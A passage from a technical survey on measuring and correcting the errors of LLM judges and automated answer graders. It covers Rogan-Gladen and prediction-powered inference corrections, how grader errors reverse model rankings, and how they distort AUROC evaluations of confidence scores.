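| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.7% / 0.1% | 69.3% / 11.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.4% / 10.3% | 58.9% / 45.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.7% / 17.0% | 77.6% / 58.0% |

Without the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 11% of the wrong answers but rejected 31% of the correct ones. The two small Qwen models accepted about half of the wrong answers. Giving Opus the passages that the answering system had retrieved barely helped, since eight passages can't confirm a statistic calculated from hundreds of papers.

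Without the reference, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that could query the database directly, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched text. The database system made mistakes such as calculating a mean instead of a median, which produce a precise and believable number. Showing Opus the queries and their results lowered its FPR on the database system's answers, but only to 26%. With the reference, it was 0.8%.

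*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference helps most when it is the only acceptable answer. It reports a balanced accuracy of 0.919 for a judge with the reference and 0.645 for one with neither the reference nor relevant background knowledge. It also concludes that a reference does harm when it is one of many acceptable outputs. This is a risk on AmbigQA if the prompt leaves out some of the valid answers.

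### How lenient are LLM judges?

Researchers often describe LLM judges as lenient, meaning they have a high TPR and a high FPR. Some judges clearly are lenient, even when they have the reference. Thakur and colleagues' scores for Llama 3 8B as a judge imply an FPR of at least 60% on Llama 2 13B Chat's answers. The same judge had an FPR of 54% on the unedited GPT-4 answers in EMBER. Mistakes in the labels can't explain most of those false positives, because GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 13% of the same wrong answers.

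Not all LLM judges are lenient, though. GPT-3.5 was strict on those EMBER answers, accepting 15% of the wrong ones and rejecting 25% of the correct ones. In the solar cell study, Qwen3 8B was more lenient than Qwen3 14B with the reference, and Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no errors of either kind.

You can't tell from error counts alone whether a judge is lenient. On AMA-Bench, Qwen3-32B made about twice as many false negatives as false positives, but its false positive and false negative rates were both 7%. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones, but there could be few lenient errors because few of the answers were wrong.

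## Correcting a benchmark score for the grader's errors

Once auditors have measured a grader's TPR and FPR, they can use simple algebra to estimate the score that human annotators would have given. A benchmark can then keep using a cheap, imperfect grader on thousands of answers while people label only a few hundred.

### How the errors shift the score

For a model with true accuracy θ, the average raw score p follows from the two rates, as before:

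p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

The main example in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, is a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. For every 100 answers, it gives these results:

| True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Raw score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 18 | 54% | +14 points |
| 75% | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75% | 0 |
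| 90% | 81 | 3 | 84% | −6 points |

The raw score is right only when false positives and false negatives cancel, which happens at a true accuracy of θ = FPR / (FPR + FNR), here 0.30/0.40 = 75%. The raw score is too high for models below this accuracy and too low for models above it. The crossover can fall almost anywhere, depending on the grader's error rates. On AmbigQA, contains match had an FPR of about 1% and an FNR of 36%. Its crossover is therefore near 3%, and it understates the accuracy of almost every model.

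### Inverting the formula

Solving the equation for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a raw score of 54% becomes (54 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 40%, and 84% becomes 90%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, where the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges.

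The correction needs human labels because a raw score of 54% fits two explanations equally well: this judge graded a model that is 40% accurate, or a perfect judge graded a model that is 54% accurate. Grading more answers with the same judge can't show which is true. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for judges that compare pairs of answers.

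The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the inputs. If the raw score is off by 1 point, the corrected score is off by 1.25 points when J is 0.8, but by 10 points when J is 0.1. When J is 0, every model gets the same expected score, so accuracy can't be recovered from it. When J is small, the formula can return an accuracy below 0% or above 100%, which Lee and colleagues replace with 0% or 100%, respectively.

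### A confidence interval, step by step

Suppose a model has answered 3,300 questions. The auditor picks 300 answers at random for people to label (the calibration set), and the judge alone grades the other 3,000 (the test set).

| | Answers | Judge accepts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set, truly correct | 210 | 189 | TPR 90% |
| Calibration set, truly wrong | 90 | 9 | FPR 10% |
| Test set | 3,000 | 2,040 | raw score 68% |

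The corrected score is (0.68 − 0.10)/0.80 = 72.5%. The usual 95% interval for the raw score, 66.3% to 69.7%, doesn't contain the corrected score because it accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for the judge's errors.

The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also allows for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR. They take it from a 2014 paper by Lang and Reiczigel on estimating how common a disease is.

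1. Move each proportion slightly towards one half, so that a judge with no observed errors doesn't look perfect. This means adding one accepted and one rejected answer to each calibration group, and about 1.92 of each to the test set. The TPR becomes 190/212 = 89.6%, the FPR becomes 10/92 = 10.9%, and J becomes 0.788. The corrected score is still 72.5%.
2. Calculate the standard error, where n, m₁ and m₀ are the adjusted numbers of test answers, correct calibration answers and wrong calibration answers:

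   SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / J

The three terms are 0.000072, 0.000231 and 0.000080, which give a standard error of 2.5 points. The method shifts the centre of the interval, here by 0.02 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that centre, from 67.7% to 77.4%.

The TPR contributes the largest of the three variance terms, and the test set contributes only about a fifth of the total. Running the judge on an unlimited number of further answers would therefore narrow the interval only from about ±4.9 points to ±4.4. A much narrower interval requires more human labels or a better judge.

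Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test answers, 200 labels and the 90%/30% judge. The method's interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the crossover.

### Dividing the labels between correct and wrong answers

In the standard error, the TPR term is multiplied by θ² and the FPR term by (1 − θ)². The corrected score of a strong model therefore depends mainly on the TPR, and most of the labels should go to correct answers. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges with few errors:

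wrong answers / correct answers = (1/p − 1) × √(FPR/FNR)

They suggest labelling a pilot set first, for example 10 answers of each kind, and using the error rates measured on it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In the worked example, the ratio of wrong to correct answers is (1/0.68 − 1) × 1 = 0.47, or about 96 wrong answers and 204 correct ones.

In their simulations, this rule gave shorter intervals than an even split. But the random sample in the example already contained 90 wrong answers and 210 correct ones, which is close to the split the rule recommends. The variance formula implies that a random sample is close to the best split whenever the FPR and FNR are similar. Reaching a chosen split may also mean labelling answers that are then not used. The rule is mostly useful as a reason to avoid an even split when the aim is a corrected score.

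### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without using the TPR and FPR. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the raw score. In the example, the judge accepted 198 of the 300 labelled answers (66%), but 210 were correct (70%). Its score on these answers was 4 points too low, so PPI raises the test score from 68% to 72%.

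A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human score and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two scores:

estimate = human score on labelled answers + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

With λ set to 1, the method is ordinary PPI, and with λ set to 0 it uses only the human labels. The value that minimises the variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the labels. Here it is 0.68, so the estimate is 70 + 0.68 × 2 = 71.4%. If the judge is useless, λ falls towards zero and the method relies on the labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero.

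| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 68.0% | 66.3% to 69.7% (ignores judge errors) |
| 300 human labels alone | 70.0% | 64.8% to 75.2% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 72.5% | 67.7% to 77.4% |
| PPI | 72.0% | 68.1% to 75.9% |
| PPI++ | 71.4% | 67.9% to 74.9% |

With 3,000 extra verdicts from a fairly good judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is barely more precise than one from the 300 labels alone, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Both versions of PPI also use the share of correct answers in the random sample, which was 70%.

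Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, which is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Another test of the methods used 414 to 494 human votes between pairs of chatbots, with 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, and they seem to have added nothing useful, since by the textbook formula the 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide.

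*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for reducing estimation error when the labelled set is small. The method finds the accuracy, TPR and FPR that together make the observed counts most probable, but restricts the two rates to ranges that are plausible given the labels. The restriction adds a small bias but reduces noise. On toxicity and safety data, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of methods such as PPI++, roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. Applying the method separately to answers on which the judge was more or less confident lowered the error by up to about 30%.

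### Why the labelled sample matters

PPI's extra precision depends on the labelled answers being a random sample of the answers to be scored. Suppose the auditor in the example had deliberately labelled 150 correct and 150 wrong answers, and the judge's TPR and FPR were still 90% and 10%. The judge would then make 15 false negatives and 15 false positives, so its average error would be zero. Rogan-Gladen would still give 72.5%, but PPI would leave the score at 68%, and PPI++ would lower it to about 63% because it would treat the 50% base rate, which the auditor chose, as evidence about the model.

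Lee and colleagues chose Rogan-Gladen for this reason. They simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 50% and calibration sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen was unbiased across that whole range. The formulas imply an error of 10 points for PPI at either end of it.

The better method therefore depends on where the labels come from. PPI++ is better if the auditor can label a random sample of the answers being scored. Rogan-Gladen suits a calibration set with a different mix of correct and wrong answers, provided that J is high and the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set and the scored answers. An auditor who oversampled wrong answers can also weight them back to their true share before using PPI.

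### When the correction helps and when it harms

Correcting a score removes bias but adds noise, so it helps only if the bias was larger than the added noise. A model with a true accuracy of 75% already gets the right average score from the judge with a 90% true positive rate and a 30% false positive rate, so correcting it would only make the result less precise.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark where the true accuracy is known. The judges read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided, without a reference answer, whether it led to the correct option. About a third of the questions served as the calibration set. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B judged by Mistral Large, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Borrowed rates" are the judge's TPR and FPR on answers from another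 model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | J | True accuracy | Raw score | Rogan-Gladen, own rates | Rogan-Gladen, borrowed rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 | 73.8% | 77.6% (75–80) | 72.0% (59–83) | 66.8% (57–75) | 74.2% (70–78) |
| Biology | 0.09 | 76.6% | 69.9% (66–74) | 57.5% (0–100) | 24.4% (0–44) | 80.6% (76–86) |
| Law | 0.14 | 33.4% | 72.3% (69–75) | 1.9% (0–38) | 35.1% (0–65) | 37.0% (32–42) |

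The raw score was wrong in every subject, by as much as 39 points in law, but in biology it was closer to the truth than either Rogan-Gladen estimate. In law, the Rogan-Gladen estimate with borrowed rates was within 2 points of the truth, but this was mostly luck, since its interval was 65 points wide.

PPI++ was within 4 points every time, but this accuracy came more from the labels than from the judge. In biology, the 239 labels alone would have given an interval of about ±5 points, roughly the same as the PPI++ interval.

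Borrowed rates caused the largest errors when Fiedler compared the two models. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same TPR and FPR to both models divides the raw difference by J, which can't change its sign. The corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. In maths, where the models were almost tied, the same method put Gemma 9 points behind, and the interval again excluded the true difference.

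Even when the grader's rates are measured separately for each model, correcting the scores can make a ranking less accurate if there are too few labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred them, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. With 10% of the data labelled, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of random splits of the data, compared with 46% for the corrected scores. With 40% labelled, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

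J was about 0.8 or more in the rebuilt tables for AmbigQA, HotpotQA and NQ-Open, where the LLM judges saw a reference answer, so dividing by J is much less of a problem there. Borrowing true and false positive rates is still risky, even for a good judge.

### Checking that the rates carry over

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the grader has the same TPR and FPR on the calibration and test sets. If it doesn't, the corrected score is off by

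[θ × (change in TPR) + (1 − θ) × (change in FPR)] / J

where each change is the actual rate minus the borrowed one, and J comes from the borrowed rates. This rearranges a formula from Fiedler, who found that it explained 5.4 of the 7.3 points of error in one maths estimate.

In Badshah and Sajjad's data, Llama 3.1 70B, used as the judge, accepted 73.7% of DeepSeek-V3's AmbigQA answers. Correcting that score with the judge's TPR (94%) and FPR (2%) on the other four models' answers gives 77.9%. The annotators accepted 84.3%, so the correction removed less than half of the error.

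Fiedler proposes measuring J for each answering model and checking whether the difference between models could be zero. A clear difference is a good reason not to share rates, but an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In the maths test, the interval included zero and the borrowed rates still failed.

A judge can also have the same J on two models when its TPR and FPR differ between them. Suppose its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10% on the first model, but 80% and 0% on the second. J is 0.8 for both, yet correcting the second model's score with the first model's rates would make it 12.5 points too low. Comparing the TPR and FPR separately is safer.

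The most direct check is to label a fresh random sample of the new model's answers, apply the borrowed rates to the judge's verdicts on that sample, and compare the result with the human score. With 100 labels and a judge like the one in the worked example, the margin of error is about 7 points, even ignoring uncertainty in the borrowed rates, so this check can catch only a large mismatch.

The rates may also change because the mix of answers changes. If a judge is more lenient with long answers, its overall FPR will be higher for a wordier model, even if its FPR at each length stays the same. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and then averaging the corrected scores, weighted by group size. This requires enough labelled answers, both correct and wrong, in every group.

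### evalstats and tests on judge scores

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people, then run significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice to measure how often it finds a significant difference between two equally good systems. A test at the usual 5% level should do so 5% of the time. In one simulation with correct/incorrect verdicts, it did so about 37% of the time, even though Cohen's kappa was 0.81.

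Kappa can't prevent this because the judge's bias affects the two systems differently. If a judge gives long answers higher scores and one system writes more of them, that system scores higher without being better. In a control simulation without such bias, the error rate stayed at 5%.

Arawjo's package, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common significance tests and to confidence intervals. Across about 3.7 million simulated trials with biased and noisy judges, the corrected tests' error rate stayed close to 5%. For correct/incorrect verdicts, the simulations covered only two of the nine tests, the paired t-test and Welch's t-test.

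These results assume that people label a random sample. When comparing two models on the same questions, they should label both models' answers to each sampled question. Any tuning of the judge's prompt, like the choice of a cutoff, has to use answers outside the labeled sample.

The package requires at least 15 labels per system, and Arawjo recommends 30 or more. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 30 labels would include only about three wrong answers, and the labels alone would give an interval of roughly ±11 points. Thirty labels may be enough for a valid test, but not for a precise benchmark score.

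If the judge agrees with the human labels on every answer in a small sample, PPI treats the judge as perfect and makes no correction. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to each system's labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing this in the report.

### When to label more answers by hand

With Rogan-Gladen, a weak judge can give a less precise score than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming a random calibration set and unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's FPR and FNR are equal, the condition for the correction to be worthwhile simplifies to J² ≥ 1 / [1 + 4θ(1 − θ)]:

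| True accuracy | Smallest useful J | Highest FPR and FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 15% |
| 70% | 0.74 | 13% |
| 90% | 0.86 | 7% |
| 95% | 0.92 | 4% |

The requirement is stricter for strong models because their accuracy is easier to estimate directly. In the rebuilt tables, DeepSeek-V3 would have been a useful judge on NQ-Open, where 59% of answers were correct. On TriviaQA, where 90.5% were correct, its TPR of 93% and FPR of 11% do not meet the requirement, and estimating accuracy directly from the labels would be slightly more precise.

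PPI++ avoids this problem in large samples because it can give the judge little or no weight. The question is then whether the judge adds enough to be worth the trouble. Arawjo measures this by the number of human labels that would give the same precision:

effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all answers)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For correct/incorrect verdicts, a formula in Shen and colleagues gives it from the rates:

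ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

In the worked example, ρ² is 0.60, and the 300 labels are worth about 660. The next table shows the most that a judge can multiply the value of each label, assuming it grades far more answers than people do:

| True accuracy | TPR 95%, FPR 5% | TPR 90%, FPR 10% | TPR 90%, FPR 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 97% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

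Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. In the simulations, the average gain at 0.4 was about 1.6 times. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a ρ² of 0.64 when half of the answers are correct, but only 0.17 for a model that is right 97% of the time.

Whether correction is worthwhile also depends on how long labelling takes. In the worked example, the judge's 3,000 verdicts are as useful as about 360 extra labels. One person could produce those in an hour at the ten seconds per answer that Thakur and colleagues estimate for short trivia answers. Labelling more answers is then simpler than correcting the score, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about the judge. Correction is more attractive when an expert needs several minutes to check each answer. If the benchmark has only a few hundred questions, it may be practical to label every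 answer and not use the judge.

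## Judging whether a grader is good enough to rank models or test confidence scores

Many people use a benchmark only to find out which model is better. A grader can rank models correctly even if every score it gives them is wrong, so a ranking may need no correction. But a grader that agrees with annotators on most answers can still rank models incorrectly. Researchers also use graders to test whether a model's confidence is higher for its correct answers than for its wrong ones. Both results depend on which answers the grader gets wrong, as well as how many.

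### Equal error rates keep the order

As Collot and colleagues point out, if a grader has the same TPR and FPR on two models, it multiplies the true gap between them by J (TPR minus FPR), on average. The better model therefore still scores higher on average as long as J is positive. Chance can reverse a smaller gap more easily, but adding questions reduces that risk.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark paper, tests how random judge errors affect model rankings. In 1,000 simulations, the researchers randomly flipped the judge's labels at rates based on its observed disagreement with people. The average rank correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias. Random flips treat all models alike, so the simulations don't show whether the ranking would survive errors that favor some models over others.

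### Unequal rates can reverse it

Now suppose that the better model writes long answers and the grader often rejects them. Its FPR is 5% on both models, but its TPR is 80% on the better model and 95% on the weaker one. For every 100 answers from each:

| | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 80 | 75 |
| Correct answers accepted | 64 | 71.25 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1 | 1.25 |
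| Grader's score | 65% | 72.5% |

A lead of 5 points has become a deficit of 7.5. Across both models, the grader agrees with human labels on 89% of answers, so an auditor who calculated only overall accuracy would see nothing alarming.

The difference in rates needed to erase a lead depends on how strong the models are. The next table starts from a grader with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and changes one rate for one model until a true gap of 5 points disappears:

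| True scores | Fall in TPR on the better model | Or rise in FPR on the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | 15 points | 6 points |
| 55% and 50% | 8 points | 9 points |
| 80% and 75% | 6 points | 18 points |
| 95% and 90% | 5 points | 45 points |

For strong models, a small difference in the grader's TPR from one model to another is enough to change the ranking, whereas a difference in FPR would have to be very large. This is convenient because strong models give many correct answers, which are needed to measure TPR, and few wrong ones, which are needed to measure FPR.

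### A judge that put the best system last

EVOUNA contains a real reversal from 2023, when Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge five systems' answers to the same NQ-Open questions. They report the judge's recall, which is its TPR, and its FPR can be calculated from the published precision and scores. The "lexical" column uses exact match for the search-based system and contains match for the rest.

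| Answering model | Human score | Judge's score | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Lexical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 54.1% | 65% | 12% | 65.4% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8% | 66.2% | 80% | 15% | 61.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 63.0% | 81% | 14% | 57.9% |
| Search-based system | 68.9% | 67.3% | 94% | 8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 58.8% | 83% | 13% | 50.7% |

The judge ranked Bing Chat last and the search-based system first, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.3 with the human ranking. The difference in TPR explains the reversal. With the rates it had on the search-based system's short answers, the judge would have given Bing Chat a score of about 77%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra information and unusual formatting in Bing Chat's answers lowered the judge's TPR. BERTScore produced the same wrong order, with a TPR of 92% on the search-based system and 70%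 on Bing Chat.

String matching did better. It swapped only the systems in third and fourth place, even though its scores were all about 10 to 17 points too low. On TriviaQA, it ranked all five systems as people did, although the paper concludes that no grader did so.

The paper contains two errors that affect reuse of these figures. First, it prints two different sets of human scores. The set printed with the graders' rankings puts ChatGPT-3.5 last on NQ-Open, with 63.0%. The set used here is printed next to the lexical scores, and only this set fits the published precision and recall. Second, the column labelled "Macro-F1" contains F1 for the "correct" class alone. For the judge on Bing Chat's answers, the paper gives 77.2, but the macro-F1 is about 65.5.

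There is some doubt about the order of the top two systems because different people labelled Bing Chat's and ChatGPT-4's answers, and a slight difference in strictness could explain the 1.1-point gap between them. Second annotators agreed with at least 95.5% of the labels, so such a difference could not explain why the TPR is 29 points lower on Bing Chat than on the search-based system.

The step-by-step prompt would have corrected much of the ranking. Its reported accuracy and F1 imply that the judge's TPR on Bing Chat's answers rose to 83%. The judge's FPR also rose, to nearly 30%, and Bing Chat's score went up to about 72%, roughly level with ChatGPT-3.5 and behind only ChatGPT-4.

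### A crude rule that ranked models well

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues found the opposite case, a grader with poor agreement and a nearly perfect ranking. Contains match had a Scott's pi of only 0.64 on their TriviaQA answers, but they report a rank correlation of 0.99 with the human order of nine models. That figure is an average over five random subsets of six models. The scores they publish for all nine allow a direct calculation, shown in the last column:

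| Grader | Scott's pi | Grader's score minus human score | Rank correlation, all nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains match | 0.64 | −22 to −10 points | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −4 to +3 points | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | +1 to +8 points | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | +5 to +18 points | 0.93 |

Contains match worked for ranking models because its errors were similar for every model. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, so dividing its score by the human score gives a close upper limit on its TPR. This limit ranges from 70% to 82% across the nine models. The models' true scores range from 56% to 91.5%, which is wide enough that TPR differences of that size did not undermine the ranking.

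The last column also weakens the paper's conclusion that the smaller judge ranks models better. Thakur and colleagues base this on a correlation of 0.98 for Mistral 7B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, but Llama 3 70B has the higher correlation when all nine models are included. With so few models, swapping two adjacent ranks noticeably changes a rank correlation, and some adjacent models are nearly tied. Three have human scores between 71.75% and 72.75%, a difference of four answers out of 400.

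A grader can also have a high rank correlation with human labels and still badly distort the gap between two models. Annotators put GPT-4 Turbo 7.75 points ahead of Llama 2 70B, but contains match put it only 2 points ahead, because the rule's TPR was lower on GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Someone using the contains match scores to decide whether the better model is worth a higher price would underestimate its advantage.

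Exact match did much worse, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across all nine models. It accepted only one of 400 answers from the chat version of Llama 2 13B, which annotators scored at 56.5%. It also placed the 7B base model 10 points above the 70B chat model, while annotators placed it 10 points below. Chat models tend to add words, and exact match rejects any answer with extra words.

The contains match score for the Mistral 7B base model looks wrong. Contains match accepted 57.25% of the model's answers, while exact match accepted 59.5%. An answer that equals a reference also contains it, so contains match should accept at least as many answers as exact match. Correcting the score could move the model up a place or two.

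### When the grader resembles one of the models

Answer length is the best-documented reason for unequal rates, but a grader can also favour models that reason or search as it does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Every model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. Under this method, a judge that is right on 70% of questions can give a model that is right on 90% a score of at most 80%.

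This is an extreme case because the judges had no reference answers. A judge with a reference relies much less on its own knowledge. But on benchmarks whose references are often incomplete, a judge may still have to rely on that knowledge, so the paper's advice to measure error rates for each pair of judge and answering model applies there too.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) compares ways of labelling text passages as relevant or irrelevant to a query, then uses the labels to rank search systems. It measures ranking agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of systems is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Labels based on a similarity cutoff agreed poorly with human labels on two of the test sets but still gave a tau above 0.85. Labels based on BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, gave a negative tau because they favoured the passages that BM25-like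 systems retrieve. The paper recommends checking both the labels and the ranking, and this advice also applies to answer graders.

High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee equal rates either. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), recent judges were right on 96% to 97% of cases but on only 60% to 70% of the ambiguous ones. With default settings, GLM-5.3 made 59 errors and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 63, but 86% of GLM's errors were lenient, compared with 54% of Haiku's. A lenient judge like GLM would favour whichever model most often gives vague or partial answers, and you couldn't tell this from its accuracy of nearly 97%.

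### Checking a ranking with a second judge

Without human labels, the obvious check is to repeat the ranking with another judge. *User as Code* (2026) did this for seven systems that answer questions about long conversations. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 gave lower scores than Gemini 3 Flash, by 2 to 6 points on one benchmark and less than 2 on the other, but ranked the systems in the same order. This agreement is reassuring, particularly because Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers, but the two judges could still share a bias.

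In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how far such agreement can be trusted. They had five judges compare pairs of replies from nine chatbots in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted for one of the two. Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking of the chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna, which put 15 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order, to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which each got 2 wrong.

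In 23 pairs, the users had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified it in 22, and both were wrong about the same pair, so checking one against the other did not catch the error. Requiring Luna to agree with one of them removed most of Luna's mistakes but produced a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. More data did not correct the poorly aligned judges. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna still did not identify the users' favourite in 16 of the 23. Han and Kim attribute such failures to bias, which extra verdicts from the same judge can't remove.

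These judges were predicting people's preferences, which is much harder than comparing a short answer with a reference, and users' votes are noisy. Rankings on question-answering benchmarks should therefore change less from judge to judge. Even so, agreement between two judges is only weak evidence that a ranking is right. If they disagree about a model, its answers need human labels.

### What confidence scores are and how researchers test them

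A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. A system can use it to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. Ilia and Aziz compared seven ways to produce these scores. Some use the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, with or without an adjustment for length. Others draw ten more answers to the same question and measure how much they vary or how often they contradict the original. The remaining two prompt the model, one to say whether its answer is true and the other to give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

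Researchers usually test confidence scores with the AUROC, introduced earlier for similarity scores. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calculating it requires labeling each answer as correct or wrong, usually with a grader. In Ilia and Aziz's survey, only 23% of the papers that used a grader had checked it against human judgments.

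### Random grading errors shrink every AUROC

Suppose that the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with confidence, once we know whether an answer is correct. The answers it accepts are then a mixture of correct ones and a few wrong ones, and those it rejects are a mixture of the opposite kind. Working through the possible pairs gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (precision + R − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

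where R is the share of rejected answers that are truly wrong. Both precision and R depend on the base rate. Here is the effect of a grader with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% on two confidence methods, one with a true AUROC of 0.90 and one with 0.70:

| Base rate | Precision | R | Measured AUROC, true value 0.90 | Measured AUROC, true value 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
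| 70% | 98% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 37% | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The better method always scores higher, but the two methods become hard to tell apart when the answering model is strong. When 97% of its answers are correct, most of the answers the grader rejects are correct too, so a method scores lower for correctly giving them high confidence.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability p, in which the measured AUROC is (1 − 2p) times the true AUROC, plus p. This agrees with the formula above only when half of the answers are correct. When 90% are correct and 5% of labels are flipped, it predicts 0.86 for the better method, while the formula above gives 0.77. For strong models, it therefore greatly understates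 how much label errors lower the measured AUROC.

### Errors linked to confidence change the order

A grader can change the ranking of confidence methods when its errors depend on something that also affects confidence. For example, a dataset might have 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, with half of each group long and half short. A grader that rejects every wrong answer and every long correct one has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0%. Contains match had similar rates on NQ-Open in Badshah and Sajjad's data.

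If we use brevity as a confidence score, so that shorter answers count as more confident, it does no better than chance here. Correct and wrong answers are equally long, so its true AUROC is 0.5. But all 30 answers that the grader accepts are short, while 50 of the 70 that it rejects are long, so the measured AUROC is 0.86. A good method with a true AUROC of 0.80 at every length has a measured AUROC of only 0.67, so it ranks well below brevity under this grader.

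Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, which tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, four answering models and four question-answering datasets. Answer length did about as well as genuine confidence methods when the grader used word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when the grader was an LLM judge. ROUGE-L in its usual form penalises long answers, and so does a confidence score based on the probability of the whole answer, because each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1.

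Four annotators labelled each of 450 answers, and the LLM judges agreed with them more than the other graders did. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend LLM judges for testing confidence scores, but warn that a judge may share errors with a confidence method that uses the same model. The model might give a false answer high confidence and, as the judge, also mark it correct, which would make the method look better than it is.

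A researcher can exploit these differences, deliberately or not, by choosing the grader that suits a favoured method. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a method based on the least likely word in the answer ranked in the top three in 12.5% of comparisons when they averaged over several LLM judges, and in 50% when they picked the most favourable grader each time. For a method based on answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

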